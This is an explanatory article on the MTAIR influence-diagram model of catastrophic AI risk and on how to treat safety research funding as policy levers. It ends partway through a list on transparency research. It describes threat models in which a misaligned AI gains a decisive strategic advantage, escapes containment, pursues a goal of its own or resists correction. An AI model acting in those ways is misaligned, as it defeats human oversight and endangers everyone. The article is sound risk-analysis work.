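# Policy levers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) model

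## What the MTAIR project built and how to read its diagram

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) was an attempt to put the main arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced AI into a single diagram. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A group of researchers led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander drew the diagram in Analytica, a commercial program for modelling decisions, and published their work in 2021 and 2022. They hoped to eventually use it to estimate numbers such as the probability of a given kind of catastrophe, or the chance that a given approach would prevent one, but they got much further with the diagram than with the estimates.

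Most of the diagram concerns high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The team defined this as machines that can, alone or together, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or learn to do so quickly by human standards. These tasks include the work of managers, scientists and startup founders, so HLMI would have to cope with the physical and social world as well as with text and code. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" because many readers think those terms carry assumptions about what intelligence is. The team regarded HLMI as a precursor to transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

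### The 2019 map

MTAIR grew out of a simpler map by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, who was then a PhD student at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. The map dates from August 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) sets out disputed hypotheses about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends. The hypotheses are boxes, and arrows run from them to the arguments, scenarios and research approaches that they favour or disfavour.

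One box covers whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. People who expect this have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and so to want something close to proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it. Those who don't can rely more on fixing faults as they appear. Another box covers whether capabilities will jump suddenly, which would leave less time to fix faults. Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows stood for soft relations and flows of evidence, not logical implications.

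The map was narrow by design. A reader commented that everything in it seemed to belong to the technical side of the problem. It left out deliberate misuse of AI, the possibility that AI might make nuclear war more likely, and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. One of the two authors replied that this last question seemed "like a real crux", meaning a claim that a disagreement depends on, and mentioned knowing people working on larger models. The same author wrote that the pair had not designed the map to guide anyone's choice of work, although it could be used that way.

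In October 2021 another reader began to rebuild the map in a program that could take probabilities, and reported missing arrows. Nothing connected the box on whether current machine learning scales to general intelligence with the box for a world of many powerful AIs, though the link looked obvious. A missing arrow matters little in a drawing because readers supply the link themselves, but a program can calculate only from the arrows it is given.

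### From the map to MTAIR

The MTAIR team wanted a broader map that could also perform calculations. Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), a series of eight posts on the AI Alignment Forum that began on 28 July 2021, presented a preliminary version. Manheim and Englander wrote the introduction, and Manheim wrote the closing post on how to get estimates from experts. Issa Rice and Sammy Martin covered analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. Eth wrote about the paths to HLMI and, with Martin, about the speed of progress around it. Cottier, who had by then joined the team, wrote the posts on learned optimisation and on safety agendas (programmes of technical research meant to make advanced AI safe), and worked with Eth and Martin on the post about how HLMI might fail. The team also asked readers for feedback, which it called a "critical secondary goal" and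 counted as a form of expert elicitation.

The introduction divided the project into a qualitative map of hypotheses and the relations between them, which was under way, and a quantitative model, using values from experts, that could inform decisions. The quantitative model was "largely in the planning phase" in 2021, and the series dealt mostly with the qualitative map.

A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. Its abstract describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can incorporate probability estimates, but does not specify how many had been entered. The abstract also lists the parts of the model, and governance is not among them. The parts listed are, in order, analogies and prior beliefs, the paths to HLMI, the pace of progress, learned optimisation, the effect of safety research and the ways of losing control.

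### Three ideas behind the diagram

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. In *What is an influence diagram?*, Max Henrion, who created the Analytica software, lists the main ingredients: decisions, which somebody controls; chance variables, which nobody in the problem controls directly; and an objective, which measures how satisfied the decision maker would be with each outcome. For example, whether to carry an umbrella is a decision, whether it rains is a chance variable, and how dry and unencumbered you end up could be the objective. Ronald Howard of Stanford and James Matheson refined the notation and popularized it as a companion to decision trees.

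A Bayesian network includes only the uncertain quantities. Each node holds a probability for every combination of values that its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it, can take. Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities needed. A full table for ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 entries, but if no question depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 80. Observing a node can also change the probabilities of its parents, against the direction of the arrows. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, seeing wet grass raises the probability that it rained.

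MTAIR looks very much like a Bayesian network, and David Johnston said so to Manheim in the comments on Johnston's *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (2021), since he considered a graph with conditional probabilities attached to be one. Manheim disagreed. He said the team had picked Analytica largely because it lacked other good options and he already knew the software, and that support from the company behind it was a further advantage. He also objected to large Bayesian networks in general. They require quantities to be split into discrete levels, and the number of probabilities that experts must supply grows quickly. For example, a yes-or-no node with five parents, each split into three levels, needs 243 of them. As far as he knew, no software for such networks let a team leader leave parts undefined until later, which is a serious drawback for an unfinished model.

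Analytica allows nodes to hold any real number and to depend on one another through ordinary formulas. Manheim conceded that, in exchange, the program cannot pass evidence around freely as a Bayesian network can. Users can change an assumption and see the effects downstream, but they cannot enter an outcome and have the program work out which assumptions now look more likely. This limitation is tolerable for comparing policies, where users usually want to know what would follow from a choice.

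The calculation would use the Monte Carlo method, which is named after the casino, according to Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation*. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates everything that depends on those values, and repeats the process many times. In a small example from Analytica's *Probabilistic calculation*, the output C is the sum of A, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and B, which has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. On the first run, the program draws 10.74 for A and 5.09 for B, so C is 15.83. Over six runs C averages 16.75, although its true mean is 15, so six runs are far too few. With plain Monte Carlo, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it.

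In a completed MTAIR model, each run would represent one possible future, with its own date for HLMI and answers to the disputed questions. The share of runs that ended in catastrophe would be the estimated probability of catastrophe.

### Nodes, arrows and colours

The introduction to the series describes two primary types of node in MTAIR, variable nodes and modules. A variable node represents a hypothesis, a crux or some other uncertain quantity. A module contains its own nodes and arrows.

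| What the reader sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| Oval or rounded rectangle with a thin outline | A variable node |
| Rounded rectangle with a thick outline | A module, which opens into another diagram |
| Title in italics | An alias node, a copy of a node whose original usually sits in another module |
| Small square | AND, OR or NOT |
| Small arrowhead that reaches no other node | A link to a node elsewhere in the model |
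| Colour | A grouping for the reader's convenience, which can change from one part to the next |

The small squares in MTAIR's diagram are logical connectors, and nobody chooses their values. Analytica marks decisions with rectangles and objectives with hexagons, as described in its *Classes of variables and other objects*, so readers who know the software could mistake the squares for decisions.

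The model uses AND and OR connectors to estimate when HLMI will arrive. The team listed several routes to HLMI, including present-day deep learning with ordinary improvements, evolutionary algorithms and the emulation of a human brain. A route generally succeeds once it has both the hardware and the software it needs (an AND), and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds (an OR). If the estimates have independent errors, the OR is likely to give a date that is too early because it selects the earliest estimate, and the AND is likely to give one that is too late because it selects the latest. The team noted that these biases are in opposite directions, but could not tell which was larger and corrected for neither.

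Alias nodes make the diagram easier to read. According to Analytica's *Alias nodes*, a variable has one original node and any number of copies, so a modeller can show its influence in another module without drawing an arrow across the whole model. Aliases can also be confusing, because where one module contains an alias from another, Analytica may draw a two-headed arrow between the modules even though the influence runs only one way.

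MTAIR has no real loops, so following the arrows from any node never leads back to it. The team acknowledged that this made feedback hard to represent. For example, AI short of HLMI might raise economic output, which would then fund more AI. Analytica does permit loops in a model that runs over time, provided the loop includes a delay.

The diagram's arrows need the most careful reading. According to Analytica's *Diagram window*, an arrow from A to B in the software means that A appears in the definition of B, so a change in A can change B. The MTAIR team used arrows more loosely, to mean that information about the first node affects the probability estimate for the second. Some arrows in the diagram are causal and others are not.

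Someone who sees wet grass should raise their estimate that it rained, but watering the grass does not cause rain. An arrow from "wet grass" to "rain" would therefore help someone estimate whether it rained, but not decide how to make it rain. Anyone who wants to compare policies with MTAIR has to check, for each arrow, that changing the first node would change the second.

### The top-level diagram

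The top level of MTAIR is one page, on which most of the nodes are modules. Information flows broadly from left to right.

The inputs are on the left, in blue. Three cover technical progress: one for neuroscience and neurotechnology, one for computer hardware, and one for AI progress and what HLMI would require. A fourth, "Race to HLMI", covers competition to reach HLMI first. The fifth covers analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as lessons from human evolution, which the team used to ground the debates over when HLMI will arrive and how fast things will move afterwards.

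The middle of the page, mostly orange, contains hypotheses about the medium term. They cover the paths to HLMI and the speed and smoothness of takeoff, the growth in capabilities around the time HLMI appears. They also cover mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a training process produces a system which pursues a goal of its own. The standard analogy is natural selection, which favoured reproductive fitness but produced humans, who often pursue pleasure instead.

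The diagram shows safety agendas in green along the top, with arrows leading to the hypotheses below. The timing of HLMI affects the agendas because it determines how long researchers have to finish them.

The bottom right of the diagram shows conditions that lead to failure, in yellow, and the failure modes, in red. One red node is Misaligned HLMI, and two orange nodes beside it represent ways of preventing it. Developers might align HLMI ahead of time, which means giving it the right objective (outer alignment), making sure it adopts that objective (inner alignment) and, if necessary, doing foundational research first. Or they might correct course as they go, for instance by keeping HLMI corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

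The main outputs are two red modules. Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI covers cases where a single HLMI, or a coalition, gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to overcome all opposition) and then causes an existential catastrophe. Loss of Control covers "creeping failure", in which small problems pile up while people come to depend on systems they no longer control, even if nobody seizes power.

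The team gave an example of how a dispute on one side of the diagram can affect the other side. People disagree about whether HLMI will act as an agent. If it does, it is more plausible that it will try to modify itself or design successors. People also disagree about whether it could do so. The answer partly determines the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the probability of catastrophe. Readers could reject any value or arrow in that chain.

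### What a finished model was for

The introduction also contains a simpler, notional diagram. Blue nodes stand for disagreements and hypotheses, and red nodes for catastrophe scenarios. Green nodes stand for proposed "technical or governance agendas" that bear on the hypotheses and, through them, on the catastrophes. A treaty or a licensing rule could therefore be a green node, as could a research programme. In the team's actual top-level diagram, however, the green nodes are safety agendas.

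The team said a completed model could give a rough probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular approach prevents one. Experts would supply probabilities, or beliefs about the model's structure, alongside any available data. Users could then run the model with a weighted average of the experts' inputs, the inputs of a few experts they trusted, or their own numbers.

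The team thought that even people who did not believe the model's outputs might get some use from them as indicative values in formal decision-making methods. Its example was deciding whether to pursue a given alignment strategy. A funder could use the model to ask how the strategy's payoff would change if hardware progress sped up, or if more of the existential risk came from near-term failures.

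## What makes a node a policy decision

Before a funder can compare strategies with a diagram like MTAIR's, someone has to mark which parts the funder can choose and which it can only estimate. Influence diagrams were designed to make this distinction. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy's *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* traces the method to a 1973 project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in which analysts at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether to allocate more resources to intelligence. The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of work from around 1980.

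### Variable, decision and value nodes

MTAIR's variable nodes are what decision analysts call chance nodes. A decision node holds a list of alternatives, from which a person picks one. For example, Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, treat whether to smoke as a decision variable and whether the smoker develops lung cancer as a chance variable.

A value node, which Analytica calls an objective, gives each outcome a score. A textbook appendix, also titled *Influence Diagrams*, requires "one value measure", so everything that matters about an outcome must be scored on a single scale. Modellers can split the score across several value nodes if they add the parts together.

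The same quantity can be a decision in one model and a chance variable in another. In an example from Analytica's documentation, a firm bidding for a contract models the size of its bid as a decision and whether the bid wins as a chance variable, although the organisation that asked for bids decides who wins. Similarly, a licensing rule for AI developers is a decision for a legislature and a chance variable for a charity that hopes for one.

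A node's shape does not always show whether it is a decision. Analytica also has a "general variable", drawn as a rounded box, and according to the documentation, modellers should start with it when they aren't sure what kind of variable they want. A rounded box in an unfinished model could therefore be a decision that nobody has labelled yet.

An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities there depend on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a value node means that the score depends on the starting node. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker will know when choosing.

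Once all this is in place, the rule for ranking options is to choose the one with the highest expected value:

Expected value of option d = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if the actor chooses d) × V(d, o)

Here V(d, o) is the score of outcome o after option d, including the option's cost. Decision analysts usually score outcomes in "utility", which can account for a dislike of risk, but a simple example can use money or any other unit.

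### Four requirements for a usable lever

Each part of that formula has to come from somewhere, so a node needs four things before anyone can use it as a policy lever:

1. a named actor who is able to make the choice;
2. a list of options for that actor, which usually includes doing nothing;
3. a stated effect of each option on later nodes;
4. a cost or value that puts the options on one scale.

Many things that people want more of cannot be chosen by any single actor. International coordination, for instance, is the joint result of many governments' choices.

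The clarity test from decision analysis is a good way to check the list of options. As Heckerman and Shachter describe it, a variable passes if a clairvoyant who could see the past, present and future could say which state it is in. "Better governance" fails because two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether it had happened. "Require a licence for any training run above a stated amount of computing power" comes much closer to passing.

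The stated effect has to reach the value node by some path, or the choice will not affect the ranking. Without a cost, the best policy is always to do more of everything that lowers the risk.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a funder can pay 1 unit for a research programme that cuts the chance of a 100-unit loss from 20% to 18%. The expected value is −20 without the research and −19 with it (−18 for the remaining risk and −1 for the research), so funding it is better. If the research cost 3 units, the expected value with it would be −21, and not funding it would be better. The break-even price is 2 units.

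The ranking depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction. Someone who thinks the research would cut the risk by only half a percentage point should not give up 1 unit for it, even though they agree it helps.

### Funding research, succeeding, and finding out

A single node called "safety research" could refer to somebody choosing to fund the research, to the research succeeding, or to somebody learning that it succeeded, and only the first of these is a decision.

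In the example, the risk could fall from 20% to 18% because the research has a 20% chance of success if the funder pays for it and no chance otherwise, and success would halve the risk to 10%. The average risk after funding is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%, which is 18%. The funder chooses whether to fund the research, not whether it succeeds, so the decision reduces the risk by 2 points on average. A reader who mistook success for the decision would credit the funder with a 10-point reduction and conclude that funding is well worth its price of 3 units, when it is worth only 2.

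Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* works through a medical version of the same problem. A physician decides whether to recommend a treatment. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and recovers or doesn't. The recommendation is the only decision node. Some patients follow the recommendation, some do the opposite, some would always take the treatment, and some never would. The recommendation changes nothing for the last two groups, however good the treatment is. A funder of safety research is in a similar position, because the research has to work and developers then have to use it.

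Finding out what happened is also a separate event. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter describes a manufacturer that tests a sample of its product to learn whether the production process has drifted. If the manufacturer isn't sure what the test showed, Shachter adds another node, called "Report", for what the manufacturer saw. A published claim that an alignment method works would be a node of this kind, since it is evidence of success but can be wrong.

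Information can be worth paying for even when it doesn't change the thing it describes. Bielza and colleagues show this with an electricity company choosing between a conventional reactor, with an expected profit of $7.76 billion, and a more advanced, riskier one, with an expected profit of $5.496 billion. Without further information, the company should build the conventional reactor. For $1 billion, it can first test the components of the advanced design. The test doesn't make the reactor safer, but it lets the company build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise. This raises the expected profit to $8.13 billion, after subtracting the cost of the test.

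A test is useful only if its result can inform a later decision, a link drawn as an arrow from the result to the decision. If a model of AI risk has no later decision, such as whether to deploy a system, learning that research succeeded changes only people's estimates.

Heckerman and Shachter point out that nobody can observe the result of a decision before making it. A funder deciding on a grant today cannot know whether the research will succeed, and so has to average over success and failure.

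### Conditioning and intervening

A funder could not learn what success causes from even a perfectly reliable report of success. Ordinary probability theory has a notation, P(Y | X), for the chance of Y given that we see X, but none for the chance of Y given that we make X happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) writes the latter as P(Y | do(X)) in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*. In a procedure Pearl compares to surgery, the modeller calculates it by cutting X off from whatever normally determines it, setting X to the chosen value, and leaving every other mechanism in the model unchanged.

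His policy example is taxation. Governments raise and lower taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so past data mix the effects of taxes with those of the conditions that prompted them. Someone judging a new tax wants to compare policies under the same conditions, so they need to cut the link between conditions and taxes.

The same thing can happen with safety research. In the next illustrative example, AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. Slow progress gives researchers more time, so they are more likely to succeed, and it also makes misalignment less likely for other reasons.

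| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the research succeeds | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of misalignment if it succeeds | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of misalignment if it fails | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The research has an overall probability of success of 0.4, and progress is slow in three-quarters of the cases where it succeeds. For an observer who hears that it succeeded, the probability of misalignment is therefore 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.375. If the observer hears instead that it failed, progress was probably fast, and the probability is 0.60.

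Now suppose somebody could make the research succeed or fail. This would not affect the speed of AI progress, so both speeds keep their probability of 0.5. The probability of misalignment is 0.45 if they make the research succeed (the average of 0.3 and 0.6) and 0.55 if they make it fail (the average of 0.4 and 0.7).

Observing success rather than failure lowers the probability of misalignment by 22.5 percentage points, but causing success lowers it by only 10. The other 12.5 points arise because success is favorable evidence about the speed of progress. A funder with 100 units at stake who confused the two effects would pay up to 22.5 units to guarantee success, when the guarantee is worth only 10.

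### Getting the effect right

A modeller can avoid this problem by adding a decision node with no parents. Since nothing in the model influences the choice to fund, making that choice gives no evidence about how fast AI is progressing. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) does this for medical treatments, giving each intervention its own box with a single arrow to the variable it sets.

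For example, suppose funding raises the research's chance of success by 10 points, from 0.6 to 0.7 if progress is slow and from 0.2 to 0.3 if it is fast. The overall probability of misalignment then falls from 51% to 50%. With 100 units at stake, the grant is worth 1 unit.

This works only if every arrow on the paths from the decision to the outcome is causal. A modeller might leave out the speed of progress and draw one arrow from research success to misalignment, with a misalignment probability of 0.375 if the research succeeds and 0.60 if it fails. Those numbers are correct for someone who only observes whether the research succeeds. But if the modeller then attaches the funding decision, a 10-point rise in the chance of success appears to cut the chance of misalignment by 2.25 points instead of 1. At a price of 1.5 units, the grant would look worthwhile but actually lose half a unit.

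If the model does include the speed of progress, the modeller can adjust for it. In Pearl's account, this means comparing cases in which the common cause has the same value and then averaging. Success lowers misalignment by 10 points whether progress is slow or fast, so the average effect is 10 points. A modeller cannot adjust this way for a common cause missing from the diagram. The leading developers' level of care could easily be such a cause, since careful developers might both fund better research and make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

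Arrows drawn for prediction are often causal. Pearl recalled in an interview that the people who developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s "did not dare" to state causal assumptions explicitly, but always drew causes as parents and effects as children. So although MTAIR's arrows follow inference, many may well be usable for policy.

A policy can also have side effects, which need their own arrows. Heckerman and Shachter raise this as an objection to Pearl's idea of an intervention that sets one variable and has no other direct effects. They imagine making someone wealthy by giving them money and telling them it is stolen. For most people, this would affect happiness directly as well as through wealth. Heckerman and Shachter instead draw the actual decision and require everything it affects to be downstream of it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019)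 calls this the "causal decision-consequences property".

Safety research could have side effects too, for instance by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. Suppose the grant in the example also raised the chance of fast progress from 50% to 55%. The probability of misalignment would then be 51.7%, compared with 51% if the funder did nothing. A diagram with no arrow from funding to the speed of progress would show the grant as beneficial when it was slightly harmful.

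### An earlier model that drew the interventions

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) included a diagram with explicit decision nodes five years before MTAIR's posts appeared. Its model, ASI-PATH, covers a narrower set of scenarios than MTAIR does. In these scenarios, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes a catastrophe.

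The backbone of ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a method that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear plants. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through AND and OR connectors to the events that could produce it. Barrett and Baum give six conditions for catastrophe:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody creates a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
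- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

An AND joins the six, so preventing any one of them is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum then attached five interventions to the tree, drawing them as rectangles so that nobody would confuse them with uncertain events.

| Intervention | What it involves | What it influences in the model |
|---|---|---|
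| Review boards | Judging how risky research projects are, and stopping or redirecting the dangerous ones | Each route to a seed AI, and whether developers build a superintelligence with no containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, open platforms for safe development, norms of responsibility | Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe |
| Enhancing humans | Brain–computer interfaces or similar technology, so that people can keep up with AI | Whether limits on a slow takeoff fail |
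| AI confinement | Restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software | Whether a superintelligence escapes containment |
| AI enforcement | Other AIs that stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage | Whether a superintelligence escapes containment |

Review boards have a separate arrow to each route to a seed AI, because they may work better against some routes than others. A design modelled partly on the human brain might need a large dedicated project, which a board could find and inspect, whereas an AI that emerged from the internet would be harder to stop. Encouraging safety research has 30 relations, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five ways of failing and two periods (before and during takeoff). Barrett and Baum also discuss weaknesses that the diagram leaves out. For example, a national review board might have no power over foreign projects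 without a treaty, and could miss secret projects.

But Barrett and Baum quantified none of it. The variables are true or false, and they explained that many of the parameters were so uncertain that estimating them properly would take research beyond the scope of the paper. They were also unsure about parts of the structure. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, with a connector marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one measure would be enough or all four would be necessary. With a 50% chance of each measure failing independently, the measures as a whole would fail about 6% of the time if one was enough and about 94% if all four were necessary.

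ASI-PATH therefore meets only part of the four-part test. It includes the interventions and shows where each would act, but not how large the effects would be. Barrett and Baum list possible actors in general terms, including governments, companies, universities and funding bodies, but don't say which would make which choice. The model has no costs and no value node, and they deliberately left open what should count as a major global catastrophe. A government could use the model to see how a review board might help, but not to decide whether to set one up or spend the money on confinement research instead.

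Barrett and Baum wrote that putting real numbers on the model was an important task for future work. A decade later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk was still primarily qualitative, which made it hard to use for prioritising mitigations or comparing policies.

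## The research levers: how each safety agenda was modelled

The row of green modules for safety agendas is MTAIR's nearest equivalent to Barrett and Baum's interventions. Cottier published the team's account of them on 5 November 2021, warning that this part of the model was much less finished than the rest and covered only "a few aspects of safety agendas". The team had more work to do, and it often couldn't find a clear explanation of how an agenda's success would reduce the risk.

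The account discusses "three (or perhaps two and a half)" approaches: IDA, foundational research and transparency. The diagram also includes a synthesized utility function, with almost no description. The modules for IDA and foundational research each end in a node for whether the research succeeds, which later parts of the model use to estimate the chance of Misaligned HLMI.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

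The team used IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) as its main example because more had been published about it than about most agendas. IDA aims to build a powerful AI through many small steps, keeping it aligned at each one. A person works with several copies of a weak AI, and together they can do more than the person could alone (amplification). A new AI then learns to do by itself what the group did (distillation), and the person repeats the process with copies of the new AI. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the hoped-for result as a system that gradually becomes both highly capable and aligned with human values.

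The output of MTAIR's module is a node called "IDA research successful". The team defined success as researchers having a clear, vetted procedure for using IDA to align the intentions of an actual HLMI. Success depends on several conditions.

IDA research has to be finished before HLMI arrives. The node "IDA research sufficient by year X" gives the date when researchers would know enough, which depends on an "Investment effect" and on randomness. Another node, "Extra time", adjusts this date for the possibility of a "fire alarm", an event that convinces people HLMI is close. If people recognise the alarm, safety research might speed up in the last years before HLMI, through new insight or more resources. The model then compares the adjusted date with the date of HLMI to determine whether the research finishes in time.

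IDA also has to be competitive, since developers might otherwise choose a cheaper or more capable system that isn't aligned. MTAIR splits this into three conditions: IDA must not be prohibitively expensive to train, it must be competitive when it runs, and a team of aligned agents must be able to outperform a single agent and reach any level of capability. The last condition would fail if some important tasks couldn't be divided among copies of an agent.

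The remaining condition is that IDA is "outer aligned at optimum", meaning that every model that scores perfectly on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer wants. This condition addresses part of Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. An AI might raise the measure without producing the thing that usually goes with it, or push the measure to extremes where the two are no longer correlated.

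As a formula, the rule is:

IDA research successful ⇔ (X − E < H) ∧ T ∧ R ∧ S ∧ O

- X is the year by which the research would be sufficient without a fire alarm.
- E is the number of years that a fire alarm saves, which is zero if nobody recognises one.
- H is the year HLMI arrives.
- T, R and S are the three competitiveness conditions (training cost, running and scaling).
- O is outer alignment at optimum.

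The symbol ∧ means "and". The subtraction is a simple way of writing the adjustment for extra time. Suppose that in one Monte Carlo run the program draws 2041 for X, 3 years for E and 2039 for H. The research is then ready in 2038, a year before HLMI, and IDA succeeds if the other four conditions also hold.

### What money can change in the IDA module

Because success requires meeting so many conditions at once, raising the chance of winning the race has a limited effect. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that IDA has a 50% chance of winning the race and a 70% chance of meeting each of the other four conditions, and that all five are independent. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.7⁴, or about 12%. A grant that raises the chance of winning the race to 60% raises the chance of success by only 2.4 percentage points.

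As the team describes the module, more investment can only make IDA research finish sooner. It can't make IDA cheaper to train or improve its objective. That seems wrong, because researchers could spend a grant on those problems. If the grant in the example also raised the chance of affordable training from 70% to 80%, the chance of success would rise by about 4.5 percentage points, and the module would leave out almost half of the benefit.

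The module has a single node for investment at the start, so it can't represent funders moving their money elsewhere after early research finds that IDA can't compete. This matters even if one defends the module by treating the four conditions as fixed facts about IDA that research can discover but not change, because some of the value of early research would then come from giving funders that choice.

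The "Extra time" node has a similar problem. A fire alarm is an uncertain event, but the increased resources that follow it come from people who decide to spend them. A funder could save money now to spend after an alarm. Tristan Cook describes a model that includes this choice, which MTAIR's module combines with luck. Funders in his model hold stocks of money, research and influence, and after a fire alarm they can spend their remaining capital at a possibly higher rate of return. Cook acknowledged that the implementation of this feature was "subtly problematic", and wasn't sure it was realistic to treat funders as a single actor.

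### The missing condition for inner alignment

The IDA module also has a more basic gap. The team noted that IDA seems to address outer alignment but not necessarily inner alignment. All five conditions in the formula could therefore hold while the resulting HLMI pursued a goal other than its training objective. The team described the rule as testing whether IDA is a workable solution for outer alignment, although the team had defined success as a procedure for aligning an actual HLMI, which also requires inner alignment.

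In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged each proposal separately on outer alignment, inner alignment, training cost and performance. Five of the proposals combine a version of amplification with another technique. Four of these add relaxed adversarial training, which looks for general kinds of situation where the system would misbehave and trains it not to. The fifth adds intermittent oversight during training.

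MTAIR could have followed this by adding an inner alignment condition to the formula. In the example above, a 50% chance of that condition holding would reduce IDA's chance of success from 12% to 6%, and the benefit of the grant that sped up the research from 2.4 points to 1.2. The team left the question open because it wasn't sure which parts of the alignment problem IDA was supposed to solve, or how a partial solution would fit into a full one.

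### Highly reliable agent designs

For foundational research, the team modelled only MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), because people in the field had discussed it the most. The hope behind HRAD is that a mathematical understanding of how an ideal agent reasons and decides would let people design an AI whose behaviour they could rely on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists decision theory and logical omniscience among HRAD's topics. Standard theories of reasoning assume logical omniscience, which means that an agent immediately knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No real machine does, so a theory for real machines has to work without that assumption. According to the same review, later agendas tried to turn such "lofty" problems into concrete problems in machine learning.

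The team first tried to model why people disagree about the value of HRAD. One candidate explanation was "realism about rationality", roughly the view that a precise theory can describe rational thought, as physics describes motion. People who believe this have more reason to expect that HRAD will produce results that apply to real AI systems. Sceptics think rationality may be a looser idea, useful for describing agents but not exact enough to build one from.

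However, the participants didn't agree that this was their core disagreement. The team wrote a separate post describing three "possible worlds", each with a different account of the core dispute, and gave reasons why each might be correct. The discussion that followed didn't produce a consensus. This was a serious obstacle for MTAIR, because its diagram can represent people's different probabilities for a claim only after someone has specified the claim.

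The team therefore drew a simpler substitute. Like the IDA module, it compares the date when the research would succeed with the date of HLMI. Two other nodes represent whether HRAD is possible and how difficult it is. A plausible reading is that HRAD succeeds if it is possible and researchers finish before HLMI arrives, and that greater difficulty delays them. The result goes directly into the module for aligning HLMI ahead of time.

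Comparing HRAD with IDA would be risky because HRAD has fewer conditions in the model. If every condition in both modules had an independent 70% chance of holding, IDA's five conditions would give it a 17% chance of success, while HRAD's two, possibility and timing, would give it a 49% chance. A funder might conclude that HRAD was almost three times as likely to work, although the difference would come entirely from how much detail the team had drawn. HRAD presumably faces other obstacles, such as whether anyone could turn the theory into a competitive AI system, but the substitute has no separate nodes for them.

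### The synthesized utility function

A utility function scores every outcome by how desirable it is. The agenda behind this node aims to build one from people's existing preferences. It starts from partial preferences, such as a person's judgement about which of two limited, imagined situations is better, and combines them by a set procedure. An AI could then use the result, or an approximation of it, as its goal.

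The researcher Stuart Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that one reason to look for a utility function is to have something stable that doesn't change over time. He recognised that the approach is limited because people have no partial preferences about situations they've never considered, so he favoured avoiding futures so exotic that our moral categories break down. It is also hard to know whether even an ideal version of the procedure would capture what people care about, and much of the agenda consists of arguments that it would.

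MTAIR places the synthesized utility function and foundational research in the module for aligning HLMI ahead of time. The team said it included only these two for simplicity and that other agendas should fit there. It did not specify conditions for the utility function agenda to succeed, a research timeline or the effect of investment. A utility function would also give developers a target but no way to make an AI adopt it, so, like IDA, this agenda leaves inner alignment unsolved.

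### Why transparency didn't fit

The team used "transparency research" as shorthand for transparency and interpretability work done with long-term safety in mind. This work aims to show what happens inside an AI system. People can inspect a finished system, inspect one during training and use what they find to guide the training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand. They can also combine these approaches. For example, an overseer who can inspect a system's reasoning can give better feedback during training.

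The team gathered several accounts of how this would reduce risk, drawing on the views of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher:

- Developers might recognise that an HLMI is bad and get a second chance to build a better one.
- Developers who understand their systems better could design better ones.
- Careful analysis might reveal how much nobody understands, which would make people more worried about HLMI.
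- Overseers could give feedback on how a system reached its output as well as on the output itself.
- Useful tools might draw the machine learning community towards deliberate design.

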